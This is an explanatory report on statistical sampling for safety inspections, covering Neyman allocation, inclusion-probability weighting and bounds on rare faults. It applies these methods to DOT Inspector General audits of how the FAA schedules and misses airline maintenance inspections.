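|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | 5,000 | 2% | 0.14 | 100 | 66 | 86 |
| Training files | 2,000 | 10% | 0.30 | 40 | 56 | 74 |
| Engine shop | 1,000 | 20% | 0.40 | 20 | 38 | 0 |

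With the correct values of S_h, Neyman allocation estimates the airline's overall prevalence of 6.25 percent with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for proportional allocation and 1.9 for a simple random sample. A regulator using proportional allocation would need about 194 inspections to match Neyman allocation's precision.

When inspection costs differ between strata, a version of the formula divides N_h × S_h by the square root of the cost of one inspection in the stratum. If an engine-shop inspection costs four times as much as the others, more of the inspections go to the cheaper strata. For the price of the original 160 inspections, the FAA could do 91 inspections of records, 78 of training files and 26 in the engine shop, and its estimate would be slightly more precise.

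All of this depends on S_h, which in practice a regulator has to estimate from earlier inspections. Suppose last year's inspectors examined eight items in the engine shop and found no problems. Even though 20 percent of the shop's items are faulty, the chance of this is 0.8^8, or 17 percent. Because all eight results are the same, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and so is N_h × S_h. The formula then assigns no inspections to the engine shop, as the last column of the table shows. The shop has 200 of the airline's 500 problems. If the FAA assumes that it has none, the expected estimate of prevalence across the airline falls from 6.25 to 3.75 percent, and this year's inspections can't correct the mistake because none of them are in the shop.

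The same thing can happen in experiments that use a small pilot study to decide how many people to assign to each group. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, points out that if every pilot result in a group is the same, the formula assigns nobody to that group in the main study. In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin measured how much precision the formula lost compared with the best allocation based on the true standard deviations. With pilots of 30 people, the average loss was infinite in six of nine cases, because some pilots led the formula to leave a group empty. In the experiment with several strata, the loss from ignoring the pilot was at most 5.6 percent.

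An estimated standard deviation can also be badly wrong when it isn't zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, find that Neyman allocation can be less precise than an even split when the groups are about equally variable or when extreme values are common relative to the overall spread. Rare faults meet the second condition because nearly all items are sound and the few faulty ones account for almost all the variation. A regulator therefore has particular reason to distrust the formula in inspection areas where problems are rarest.

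A regulator that wants to draw a conclusion about each stratum has to use the zero-findings bound to set the minimum number of inspections in each. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) describes a procedure that starts with a minimum of two units per stratum, the fewest needed to estimate the variation within it. The procedure then adds units one at a time wherever the next one most reduces the uncertainty of the overall estimate. If the first two inspections of the engine shop are clean, the upper bound on its prevalence is still 78 percent, but the procedure will not add a third because the shop's estimated S_h is zero.

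*Optimizing a mixed allocation*, an article on business surveys in Statistics Canada's journal, examines compromises between the proportional and Neyman allocations. Near the best compromise, small changes in the mix have little effect on the results, so a regulator does not need to calculate it precisely. An allocation halfway between the two would give the engine shop 10 inspections even after its clean year.

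Yamin proposes making the size of the adjustment depend on how much information the pilot provided. For two groups, the rule is to calculate a confidence interval for each standard deviation and put the midpoint into Neyman's formula. After eight clean inspections, the prevalence in the engine shop could still be as high as 31 percent, so its standard deviation could be anywhere from zero to 0.46. If the other two standard deviations are well established, using the midpoint of 0.23 gives the shop about 24 of the 160 inspections. After a small clean sample, this seems better than giving the shop no inspections or a fixed quota, because the number falls as clean results accumulate.

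### Weighting findings by the chance of selection

Regulators that target by risk inspect some items much more often than others, so the finding rate over all their inspections does not estimate prevalence. In the earlier example of 1,000 workshops, suppose that 30 of the 100 high-risk workshops and 18 of the 900 others have a serious problem. If the regulator inspects 50 randomly chosen workshops from each group and detects every problem, it will find about 15 with a serious problem in the high-risk group and one in the other. Its finding rate will be about 16 percent, although the true prevalence is 4.8 percent.

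The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each finding by the item's inclusion probability. Each high-risk workshop had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each finding there counts as 2. Each other workshop had a 1 in 18 chance, so each finding there counts as 18. The estimate is 15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48 problems, which matches the true total.

The method works for any pattern of inclusion probabilities above zero. Let y_k = 1 if item k has a problem and 0 if it does not, and let π_k be its inclusion probability. The estimate is the sum of y_k / π_k over the inspected items. If the regulator repeated the draw many times, item k would be in the sample a fraction π_k of the time and would contribute y_k / π_k each time. Its average contribution is π_k × y_k / π_k = y_k, so the average of the whole estimate is the true number of problems, wherever they are. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026)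 explain in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* that the weight 1/π_k is the number of items in the population that the inspected item stands for. The estimator does not correct for problems that inspectors fail to notice.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one year. In the example, there is about a 35 percent chance that the 50 low-risk inspections find nothing, which gives an estimate of about 30. If they find two problems, the estimate is about 66. The statistician Debabrata Basu ridiculed this weakness in 1971 with a story that *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) cites as a warning. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw in which Sambo has a 99 in 100 chance of selection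 and each of the others has 1 in 4,900. The draw selects Sambo, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If it had selected Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. A regulator that gives low-risk items a tiny chance of selection will likewise get estimates that are usually too low and occasionally much too high.

The estimator cannot account for items whose inclusion probability is zero. Their weight would be 1/0, and they never enter the sum because they are missing from the frame or deliberately excluded. If the regulator sends all its inspectors to the high-risk workshops, the weighted estimate is 30 problems on average, and it would still be 30 if the other 900 workshops had 180 problems instead of 18. More inspections under the same rule would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias. To learn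 about the excluded items, the regulator needs assumptions or another source of information. Capture–recapture methods, for example, compare two independent lists of problems.

If an inspector picks a random starting point and then takes every hundredth record, each record has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so her estimate of the total is sound. But she cannot calculate an unbiased estimate of the margin of error from her sample, because two neighbouring records can never be selected together. Dagdoug and Haziza show that the usual estimate requires every pair of items to have some chance of appearing in the same sample.

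Samples chosen by an inspector's judgement have no known inclusion probabilities. The New Zealand inspectors who decided how much to examine could not have calculated the chance of choosing any particular record, since it depended on what had caught their attention and how much time they had. An inspector's finding rate will be higher than the prevalence if she is good at picking out bad records, and may be lower if she takes the records that are easiest to reach. The results don't show which happened, and the zero-findings bound does not apply because it assumes a random draw. A judgement sample can still be the fastest way to find a problem, and a single cracked part proves that a problem exists regardless of how the inspector chose it.

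Regulators can use expert judgement without giving up known selection probabilities. In model-assisted estimation, they predict the result for every item, then use a random sample to correct the predictions. Suppose a risk model predicts 40 problems among the 1,000 workshops. The regulator inspects 100 at random and finds five problems where the model predicted four. Each inspected workshop represents 10, so the extra problem raises the estimate from 40 to 50. As Dagdoug and Haziza explain, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, provided that they do not depend on the sample. Good predictions make it more precise. To train its model on the same inspections, the regulator can use one part of the sample for training and the other for the correction.

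### Estimating an average and searching for rare failures

Estimating an airline's average compliance requires a sample that represents all its items, but finding a rare fault before it causes a crash requires looking where the fault is most likely. With 100 inspections, the regulator of the 1,000 workshops could visit every high-risk workshop and find 30 problems. It would find about 16 if it divided the visits equally between the high-risk workshops and the rest, and about five if it used a simple random sample. But only the last two designs support an estimate for all 1,000 workshops.

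Random samples are poor at finding rare faults because of the number of inspections they take. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem, the number of inspections must be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p × d):

| Prevalence | Inspections needed if they detect every problem | Inspections needed if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

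These figures are for large populations. They also apply to rare failures of AI models if the tests are a random sample of the model's uses. Carter and Woolson use the same formula to plan small trials. The cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Seven patients are enough because hearing loss is common without the treatment.

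Neyman allocation is designed for estimating averages, and it can assign very few inspections to a stratum with a rare, severe fault. The airline above might have a fourth stratum of 1,000 flight-control parts, one of which has a defect that could bring down an aircraft. Because the other 999 are sound, the stratum's standard deviation is only 0.03, and the formula assigns it three of the 160 inspections. If the regulator instead estimated total harm and counted this defect as 100 ordinary ones, the stratum would get 104 inspections. Those inspections would still have a 90 percent chance of missing the defective part, and if they did, the next estimate of the stratum's standard deviation would be zero.

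Searching for such a part requires information that narrows the population. If the manufacturer can trace the defect to a batch of 50 parts, inspectors can examine all 50 and be sure to include it. But they will learn almost nothing about the other 950, and a high finding rate in the batch would not be evidence that the rest are bad.

A regulator can pursue both aims by reserving some inspections for workshops chosen at random, whatever their estimated risk. With 100 inspections, it could make 80 in the high-risk workshops and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 900. It would give up about six of the 30 findings that a pure search would produce, but every workshop would have a known chance of selection, provided that the regulator also chose the 80 at random within the high-risk group. The reserve takes time to provide much assurance. If the regulator finds no serious problem in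 the first 20 visits, as many as 120 or so of the 900 workshops could still have one. After five years with none found in 100 different workshops, that figure would be about 25, if conditions had not changed.

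## How the FAA selects its inspections of airlines

The FAA uses both fixed intervals and risk scores to select its inspections. It began doing this in October 1998 through the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS), first at the ten airlines that carried the most passengers and, by the end of 2007, at every large US airline. The Safety Assurance System (SAS) later replaced ATOS and works in much the same way.

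The fullest evidence on how ATOS worked in practice comes from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Improve Risk Assessment Processes for Its Air Transportation Oversight* (2010). The auditors examined 20 of the 104 FAA offices that used the system. Eight oversaw major airlines and had used ATOS almost from the start. The other twelve oversaw smaller airlines and had adopted it within the previous three years. The auditors did not choose the offices at random, so their counts cannot be extrapolated to all 104.

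### Intervals and risk scores in ATOS

ATOS divided each airline's maintenance into programmes, such as de-icing, control of spare parts and the upkeep of manuals. A major airline had about 50. Inspectors assessed each programme in two ways. In a design assessment, which the FAA required every five years, they read the airline's procedures and judged whether following them would meet FAA rules. In a performance assessment, they checked whether staff did follow the procedures and whether the procedures worked.

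The interval between performance assessments depended on the programme's criticality, the FAA's rating of how likely a failure in the programme is to make an aircraft unsafe. Inspectors had to assess high-criticality programmes every 6 months, medium-criticality programmes every 12 and low-criticality programmes every 36. The programme for airworthiness directives, for example, had high criticality. These directives are FAA orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, and an airline that loses track of them may fly aircraft with known defects.

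An office with too few inspectors to keep to this schedule had to prioritise its assessments. ATOS gave every programme a baseline risk score of 84, 56 or 28, for high, medium or low criticality. The principal inspector, who leads the oversight of one airline, raised the score if inspection reports or other data pointed to problems. Each quarter, the principal inspector ranked the assessments that were due. Managers then assigned inspectors to them in that order until no inspectors were left.

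### The manual that ranked 35th

The auditors published part of one airline's ranking. This table shows nine of its programmes. The rise in points is the difference between the two scores.

| Maintenance programme | Baseline score | Current score | Rank by score | Rise in points | Rise in percent | Rank by percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft airworthiness | 84 | 141 | 1 | 57 | 68% | 2 |
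| Airworthiness directives | 84 | 123 | 2 | 39 | 46% | 4 |
| Maintenance control | 84 | 96 | 5 | 12 | 14% | below 10 |
| Weight and balance | 56 | 86 | 7 | 30 | 54% | 3 |
| Required inspection items | 84 | 84 | 8 | 0 | 0% | below 10 |
| Engineering and major repairs | 84 | 84 | 9 | 0 | 0% | below 10 |
| Cargo handling equipment | 84 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 0% | below 10 |
| General maintenance manual | 28 | 53 | 35 | 25 | 89% | 1 |
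| Service difficulty reports | 28 | 33 | 38 | 5 | 18% | 10 |

The manual programme ranked 35th, even though its score had nearly doubled. Three programmes in which inspectors had recorded no increased risk ranked 8th, 9th and 10th. A low-criticality programme had to triple its score to match a high-criticality programme with no known problems. With enough inspectors for only 20 assessments that quarter, the office would not have assessed the manual programme.

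The FAA rated manuals as low-criticality because a faulty manual alone does not make an aircraft unsafe. But mechanics work from the manual in every other programme, and the auditors pointed out that errors in it can lead to maintenance errors. Internal FAA reviewers had similarly warned in November 2008 that ATOS would miss low-criticality programmes with a high probability of risk.

The auditors recommended ranking programmes by the percentage increase in their scores, which would have put the manual first. The FAA called a redesign unwarranted. It said that earlier versions of ATOS had used percentage increases to trigger more attention, and that a large increase might occur in a programme whose failure would have limited consequences. It also noted that principal inspectors could already change the order by hand. The auditors replied that such changes were neither automated nor objective.

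The FAA was partly right about percentages, because dividing by the baseline removes criticality from the ranking. In the table, a 5-point rise in service difficulty reports (an airline's reports of equipment failures) counts for more than a 12-point rise in maintenance control, although a failure in maintenance control is more likely to endanger an aircraft. Ranking by the rise in points would avoid both extremes. The manual would come fifth, behind four programmes of medium or high criticality, and the three programmes without known problems would come last.

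In all of these rankings, a programme keeps its baseline score whether inspectors found it sound or had not examined it for years. This matters because late assessments were common, including in programmes that the FAA considered highly critical.

### Southwest Airlines and the late assessments

The FAA was supposed to assess Southwest's programme for airworthiness directives every six months, but between 2006 and 2007 its inspectors went almost 18 months without doing so. That gap overlapped with the months when 46 of the airline's aircraft flew without the crack inspections that one of these directives required. A timely assessment might have revealed the problem sooner, but only if the inspector had looked at that directive or at how the airline tracked all of them.

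In March 2007, Southwest reported the missed inspections through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which lets airlines tell the FAA about their own violations without fear of legal enforcement. The FAA supervisor overseeing the airline's maintenance accepted the report and let Southwest keep flying the aircraft before it had inspected them all. FAA inspectors who objected took the matter to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008 and then asked for an audit to establish whether other FAA offices had similar weaknesses.

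The eight FAA offices for major airlines were responsible for 422 maintenance programmes, and between fiscal years 2002 and 2009 they were late with the design assessments of 207, about half. Some programmes had gone nearly eight years without one. The US Airways office was late with 41 of its 54 programmes. Its managers said they had delayed the work because the airline was merging with America West and they thought it more efficient to review the combined procedures afterwards. Waiting saves work, but it also leaves the procedures unexamined during a merger, when they may be under particular strain.

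Seven of the eight offices were late in reviewing how airlines trained staff for required inspection items, which are maintenance tasks that could endanger a flight if done badly or with the wrong parts. Six offices were late in checking whether manuals were available to staff, and six in checking whether they were up to date. Three were late in reviewing the airworthiness directive programme, even though their inspectors had recorded increased risk in it.

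Inspectors blamed confusion about the rules, saying that FAA guidance only "suggested" a five-year cycle for design assessments. The 2001 guidance may have given that impression, but a new version in July 2007 made the interval explicit, and offices continued to miss it. At the Alaska Airlines office, inspectors said that FAA headquarters had let them restart the five-year interval for ten assessments that were almost due, because the office was moving to a new version of ATOS. After the hearings, headquarters told them to finish the assessments quickly.

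After the congressional hearings, inspectors at the eight offices completed 87 percent of the overdue design assessments. A shortage of inspectors therefore cannot fully explain the delays, although the offices may have postponed other inspections to catch up.

Performance assessments were late as well. The eight offices for major airlines missed the required interval 340 times between 2005 and 2009, and the twelve offices for smaller airlines missed it 236 times between 2007 and 2009. Of these 576 late assessments, 296 concerned high-criticality programmes. The auditors did not report how many assessments were due, so the total cannot be converted into a rate.

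Most of these assessments were late by weeks or months. At the major airlines, the average delay was 54 days for high-criticality programmes and 96 days for medium-criticality ones, somewhat more than a quarter of the interval in each case. A delay of that size adds little risk if the programme was sound at the last assessment. The long delays are more worrying. At American Airlines, inspectors did not assess two high-criticality programmes between 2005 and 2007. One monitored how often aircraft parts failed, and the other the quality of the airline's own inspections and maintenance.

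In another case, two offices that oversee small airlines assessed aircraft airworthiness 12 months late and major repairs 18 months late, and found deficiencies in both. One airline had not completed an audit of its maintenance records department. The auditors described the risk in such programmes as "unknown" until they are inspected. This is more accurate than calling it low, but ATOS had no score for unknown risk.

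### Small airlines

An office that oversaw a small airline had much the same number of programmes to assess as one that oversaw a major airline, and far fewer people:

| | Inspectors | Maintenance programmes | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small airlines | 3 to 9 | 42 to 51 | 1 to 83 |
| Major airlines | 15 to 32 | 48 to 55 | 117 to 750 |

A rule that sets the same inspection intervals for every airline therefore creates far more work for each inspector assigned to a small one. Travel added to the work of Executive Airlines' inspectors, who were based in Miami and had to go to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to see the airline's aircraft and headquarters.

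Risk scores were less useful for very small airlines. Inspectors of airlines with only one or two aircraft told the auditors that they did not have enough data for the system. With so few records, a score will mainly reflect the criticality rating that the FAA assigned in advance.

Even when inspectors found a problem, they could have trouble recording it. One small airline flew seaplanes between Caribbean islands, and long exposure to salt water made its aircraft prone to corrosion. Inspectors said that the checklist questions were too broad and left no place to report the corrosion accurately. The FAA considered such airlines too few to justify an expensive change to the software. Its decision may be a reasonable use of money, but a hazard that inspectors cannot record will not raise the programme's risk score or bring the next inspection forward.

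Long delays between training and use made matters worse. Some inspectors at small-airline offices had learned the principles behind ATOS as much as six years before they first used it. The auditors surveyed all 63 airworthiness inspectors at the twelve offices, and nearly 70 percent of those with a gap of three years or more said they could not recall the principles and apply them to the questions in ATOS.

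### Fewer required inspections

While offices were missing their deadlines, the FAA was reducing the number of inspections it required. In fiscal year 1999, an office had to carry out at least 151 maintenance inspections at an airline. By 2010 the minimum was 37 a year, a cut of 75 percent. The minimum for airworthiness directives, for instance, fell from one inspection a quarter to two a year.

In 2003, a working group recommended lowering the criticality of 15 of the 25 high-criticality programmes, which lengthened the intervals between their inspections. In March 2010, the FAA eliminated 27 programmes or merged them into the remaining 31, to remove overlapping questions and respond to inspectors who found the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) hard to use.

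Merging two checklists that contain the same questions reduces coverage only slightly, and the auditors saw merit in this aim. But they objected that the FAA had not used past inspection results to decide what to cut. The 2003 group never considered whether inspectors had found problems in the programmes it wanted to downgrade. The FAA answered that its experts had followed a documented process that managers approved, but the auditors said nobody had mentioned this process to them during the audit.

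The cuts also came during record losses in the industry, when airlines were laying off staff, closing maintenance facilities and putting aircraft into storage. These changes made it risky to assume that earlier inspection results still held.

The programmes the FAA eliminated or merged in 2010 included four of those that offices most often assessed late. Such a change reduces the number of late inspections even if inspectors make no extra visits to airlines. A later fall in late inspections would therefore be weak evidence of better coverage, unless someone also checked how many inspections took place and what they covered.

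### Whether to complete every scheduled inspection

FAA headquarters did not regard all the missed inspections as failures. Its officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that it was neither practical nor desirable to complete every inspection for its own sake. They argued that holding offices to the full schedule would leave inspectors less time for good inspections in areas of greater risk.

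In its written response, the FAA gave the example of an airline that has to rewrite its training programme for flight crews because inspectors found deficiencies. There is no point in assessing how well the programme works until the airline has finished rewriting it. An inspector might also postpone an assessment to look at something with a lower risk score that nobody had examined for a long time. The FAA wanted to leave such decisions to local offices because they knew their airlines better than headquarters did.

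The auditors agreed that inspectors should examine higher-risk programmes first, but found that they did not always do so. Between June 2008 and June 2009, offices assigned no inspector to 237 scheduled performance inspections and did not complete them. Inspectors had already recorded increased risk in some of the programmes affected. One office moved an inspection of engineering and major repairs, which was due every six months, from December 2008 to December 2012. Managers cited a lack of inspectors in 165 of the 237 cases, which suggests that most of these decisions were based more on staffing than on a judgement that the inspection could wait.

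The FAA also argued that the auditors' measure was too harsh, because offices sometimes schedule an assessment before it is due. If they then postpone it, the assessment is incomplete but not yet late. This objection may apply to some of the 237 inspections, but not to the 207 late design assessments or the 576 late performance assessments, which the auditors counted by measuring the time between completed assessments.

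According to the FAA, offices had completed 100 percent of their assigned assessments on time since headquarters began tracking them in the third quarter of 2008. But an assessment counts as assigned only after a manager has found an inspector to do it. An office could reach 100 percent by assigning ten assessments and completing all ten, even if another twenty were due. The figure therefore does not measure how much of the schedule inspectors covered.

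In April 2010, the FAA changed the software so that an assessment with no inspector assigned reappeared in the next quarter's list, marked with a ghost icon. The principal inspector could then give it a higher priority. The auditors also wanted headquarters to be able to hold offices accountable, and said the icon did not make this possible.

A limit on postponement could have satisfied both the FAA and the auditors. A local office can have good reasons to put off an assessment once, and forbidding it would waste inspectors' time on programmes that are about to change. But if an office can postpone the same assessment every quarter, the interval no longer guarantees any coverage. After two postponements, for example, the FAA could require an inspection or a signed explanation from a senior manager. The auditors held that every programme needs an inspection at regular intervals, which is harder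 to achieve with the inspectors the FAA had.

### Safety data that inspectors did not use

An FAA office can choose its inspections better, without more inspectors, by making better use of the information it already has. Airlines that report their own violations tell the FAA about problems its inspectors may never observe. If several reports over a year describe the same mistake by mechanics, the airline's earlier correction probably did not work, and its training programme needs an inspection.

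None of the offices that the auditors visited analysed these voluntary disclosures for repeated problems. Inspectors paid more attention to whether the number of disclosures had risen. That number is much harder to interpret than a repeated violation, because it can rise when an airline makes more mistakes or when it becomes more willing to report them. The FAA later told inspectors to review national trends in the disclosures when planning their work, which helps them spot problems common to many airlines. They still need to look at their own airline's reports to notice that it keeps making the same mistake.

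Inspectors also made little use of industry events when assessing risk. FAA guidance listed mergers, staff cuts, financial trouble and labour disputes as signs of risk. But when Delta Air Lines and Northwest Airlines merged in 2008, the inspectors of both airlines recorded little or no increase in risk from these factors.

When inspectors did raise a score, they often failed to explain why. At the Southwest office, they raised the scores of ten programmes without recording a reason. More than five months later they realised that they had overstated the risk, but in the meantime those programmes had taken priority over others. A recorded explanation would have let a colleague question the scores earlier and helped a new inspector decide whether the reasons still applied.

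### How SAS plans an inspection

When the auditors published their findings in 2010, the FAA was already developing SAS and expected to introduce it in 2013. It planned to use SAS to make low-criticality programmes more likely to get inspectors and to make oversight fit small airlines better. The FAA's handbook for inspectors, Order 8900.1, sets out the procedure. Suppose an airline starts to fly a new type of aircraft and hires a repair shop abroad to maintain it.

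In the first step, configuration, the FAA office records what the airline does, including which aircraft it flies, what kinds of flight it operates and which work it sends to contractors. The FAA's Safety Assurance System (SAS) uses this profile to determine which inspection areas and checklist questions apply, so configuration creates much of the sampling frame. If nobody records a new repair shop in the profile, the office may never plan a visit there.

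The principal inspector then completes a risk assessment tool, which replaced a similar one in ATOS. She rates the airline on indicators such as its financial condition, staff turnover and fleet changes. The new aircraft type would raise some of these ratings, because mechanics have less experience with it.

SAS next produces an assessment plan, which lists the design and performance assessments due in each quarter. The principal inspector can add assessments, change their order or postpone them. For this airline, she might bring forward the assessment of mechanics' training and add a visit to the repair shop.

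A manager then assigns an inspector to each assessment. If no inspector is free or the office cannot pay for the travel, the manager can record that resources are not available. The assessment then stays on record as not done, and the principal inspector can consider this in the next plan.

The inspector collects data by answering the questions on a checklist. For a design assessment, she reads the airline's procedures. For a performance assessment, she might watch mechanics at work, examine their records and ask them how they do a task. She marks a question "not observable" if circumstances prevent her from answering it.

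In the final step, analysis, the principal inspector reviews the answers, decides whether the airline must correct anything, and uses the results to reassess the airline's risk. This assessment influences the next plan, so an error in one round, such as a clean report from an inspection that examined very little, can affect which areas inspectors examine in the next.

None of these steps requires a random draw. Inspectors can also report problems they notice outside the plan, but what they notice depends on where they are and what they are doing. The FAA therefore does not know how likely most items were to be inspected, so it cannot weight its findings to estimate how common a fault is across an airline. It also lacks a simple way to check its risk ratings. If it inspected a few randomly chosen low-risk areas each year and found them as faulty as the high-risk ones, it would know that the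 ratings were wrong.

### Unresolved problems at SkyWest

In an audit published in July 2025, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had known for more than four years about problems with remote return-to-service practices at SkyWest Airlines, a U.S. regional carrier, and had not resolved them. Under these practices, staff approve an aircraft to fly again after maintenance without being present. The FAA had selected the right practices to inspect, so the weakness was in its follow-up.

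Managers at the FAA office directed inspectors to handle some violations with a method that was not in the agency's guidance. Behm told Congress that departures from the guidance could leave an airline unsure how serious a risk was. Managers and inspectors also left the office, which had no formal procedure for handing over open cases, so their knowledge of earlier problems was lost.

Inspectors did not always recognise repeat violations. In 2010, the auditors had found a similar weakness in the use of voluntary disclosures. If inspectors treat the fifth occurrence of a fault as an isolated case, they will probably ask the airline to correct only that instance and not its cause. The principal inspector also has less reason to raise the airline's risk rating. Part of the problem was that the options in SAS for documenting inspectors' actions did not fully match FAA guidance.

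### Virtual inspections at United

In 2024, DOT OIG opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of United; its report, AV2026014, is dated 18 February 2026. Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* lists in-flight engine shutdowns and emergency landings among the incidents that preceded the audit. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the auditors considered both the FAA's staffing and its travel budget insufficient.

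A third of the positions were vacant at the FAA office overseeing United's maintenance, so the office did some of its inspections virtually. AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks* reports that 109 of 273 inspections in 2024 were virtual. According to Paddle Your Own Kanoo, inspectors told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to inspect virtually when the office lacked the resources for a visit.

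A rough estimate of the lost coverage assumes that "nearly half" of the 33 reports the auditors reviewed means 16, that inspectors marked at least half of the questions "not observable" in each of those 16, and that all checklists were equally long. On those assumptions, at least 24 percent of the questions in the 33 reports went unanswered, even if inspectors answered every question in the other 17. If the reports were typical of all 109 virtual inspections, the office lost the equivalent of at least 26 complete inspections, or about 10 percent of its total for the year.

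The loss was probably not spread evenly. An inspector at her desk can read training records and manuals, but it is harder for her to examine tools or watch a mechanic replace a part. If every virtual inspection misses the same kinds of problem, adding more will not reveal them. A maintenance base might get ten inspections in a year, all virtual and all without findings. If they were a random sample, the upper bound on prevalence would be 26 percent for the kinds of problem that an inspector can detect remotely, but there would be no upper bound for other kinds. Bases far from the FAA office are likely to be affected most, because visits to them use more of the travel budget.

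The Risk Quantification Models that Behm warned about do not account for the uncertainty of virtual inspections, so they could direct even fewer visits to such places. Suppose two areas each have ten clean inspections, one set on site and the other virtual, and inspectors answered every question in the first area but only half in the second. A model that counts only inspections and findings will rate the areas equally safe, and the second may then get fewer visits the following year. A better model would use the number of questions answered and keep the risk high wherever inspectors had not been able to look. Behm was warning about what could happen, however, and did not give an example of an area that the models had wrongly ranked as safe.

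Inspectors also had trouble getting information from United's safety management system, the airline's own process for identifying hazards and deciding how to control them. The system's records could have made up for some of what inspectors missed by staying at their desks, since airline staff are present when the FAA is not. Delays in obtaining data had also slowed the work at SkyWest. Inspectors in 2010 had not analysed the reports they had, but by 2026 some could not reliably get the records.

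The FAA agreed with most of the recommendations in the United audit and, according to AltexSoft, planned changes to staffing and surveillance through 2026. Its record suggests the changes may take longer. When the United audit came out, the FAA had not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 on how it reviews airlines' safety management systems and data. In May 2026, more than nine months after the SkyWest audit, all seven of its recommendations were still open, including one to train inspectors to recognise repeated violations.

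## Why the least inspected areas can hold most of the problems

Critics may claim that a rarely inspected area holds most of the undiscovered problems, that inspectors would find problems there at the highest rate, or that inspecting it would yield the most findings in total. These claims need different evidence, because an area can hold most of the undiscovered problems and still have the lowest finding rate.

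### Undiscovered problems, finding rates and total findings

Suppose an airline has two areas. Area A has 200 items, of which 10 percent are faulty, and area B has 800 items, of which 5 percent are faulty. Inspectors choose 150 items at random from A and 40 from B, and they detect every fault in those items. The table shows the expected results, and its last column repeats the calculation for B with 20 percent of items faulty.

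| | Area A | Area B at 5% | Area B at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Problems | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Items inspected | 150 | 40 | 40 |
| Findings | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Undiscovered problems | 5 | 38 | 152 |
| Chance that the next inspection finds a problem | 10% | 5% | 20% |

At a prevalence of 5 percent, B has 40 of the airline's 60 problems and 38 of the 43 that nobody has discovered. Few undiscovered problems remain in A because inspectors have already examined three quarters of it. B accounts for only 2 of the 17 findings, so a manager who sees the tally might think it contributes little to the airline's problems.

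The regulator would still find more problems by returning to A, where fifty more inspections would yield 5 findings on average, compared with 2.5 in B. B has so many undiscovered problems because nobody has examined 760 of its items, even though each is half as likely to be faulty as an unexamined item in A. Once inspectors have examined every item in A, all the remaining problems will be in B.

If 20 percent of B's items are faulty, B has 152 of the 157 undiscovered problems, and a regulator that wants more findings should now send its inspectors there. A still accounts for 15 of the 23 findings so far because it had almost four times as many inspections. With 40 inspections, B would produce more findings than A only if more than 37.5 percent of its items were faulty.

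If inspectors detect every fault in the items they inspect, the expected number of undiscovered problems in an area is the number of uninspected items times the prevalence of faults. For A, this is 50 × 10 percent, or 5. B's expected number is higher than 5 if its prevalence is above 0.66 percent, so its items could be one-fifteenth as likely to be faulty as A's and B would still hold most of the undiscovered problems.

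B has the higher finding rate only if its prevalence exceeds 10 percent. Two findings in 40 inspections are too few to establish whether it does, because the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 17 percent. The regulator can be fairly sure that B holds more undiscovered problems than A, but it cannot tell in which area the next inspection is more likely to find one.

### The argument for moving inspections

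The argument for sending more inspectors to neglected areas has five steps:

1. Inspectors have examined a much smaller share of some areas than of others.
2. Problems in the neglected areas are not so rare that this offsets the large number of uninspected items.
3. The neglected areas therefore hold most of the undiscovered problems.
4. An inspection in a neglected area would prevent more harm than one elsewhere.
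5. The regulator should therefore move inspections to the neglected areas.

A regulator can check step 1 in its own records, if its sampling frame is complete and it excludes inspections that examined very little. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by arithmetic. Most of the disagreement is over steps 2 and 4.

Inspectors may neglect some areas because those areas are safe. They usually know something about where problems are, and in Gujarat the visits that the pollution regulator chose found more extreme polluters than random visits did. Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency chose local governments to audit at random. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of algorithms for allocating inspections and other agency resources, cites an analysis in which a machine-learning classifier would have caught nearly twice as much corruption as random selection. So if a competent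 regulator leaves an area alone, that is some evidence that the area is safe.

How strongly a lack of inspections suggests that B is safe depends on why the regulator inspected it so little. If inspectors visited B often in the past and found very little, the prevalence of problems there may well be low. If they stayed away because B is expensive to reach or the office was short of staff, their absence is no evidence about its safety. FAA managers cited a lack of inspectors for most of the scheduled inspections to which they assigned nobody. Even good evidence that B is safe may not refute step 2, because B would have to be about 15 times safer than A to hold fewer undiscovered problems.

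Another objection is that inspections may have improved the areas where they took place. This partly supports step 2, because it gives a reason to expect higher prevalence where inspectors seldom go, but it weakens step 4. A's prevalence of 10 percent may depend on frequent inspections, and OSHA's experience suggests that inspections prevent some injuries. If the regulator moved 100 of A's 150 inspections to B and A's prevalence rose to 25 percent as a result, A would have 30 more faulty items. The extra inspections in B would find 5 problems if prevalence there were 5 percent and 20 if it were 20 percent, so the airline would be worse off in both cases.

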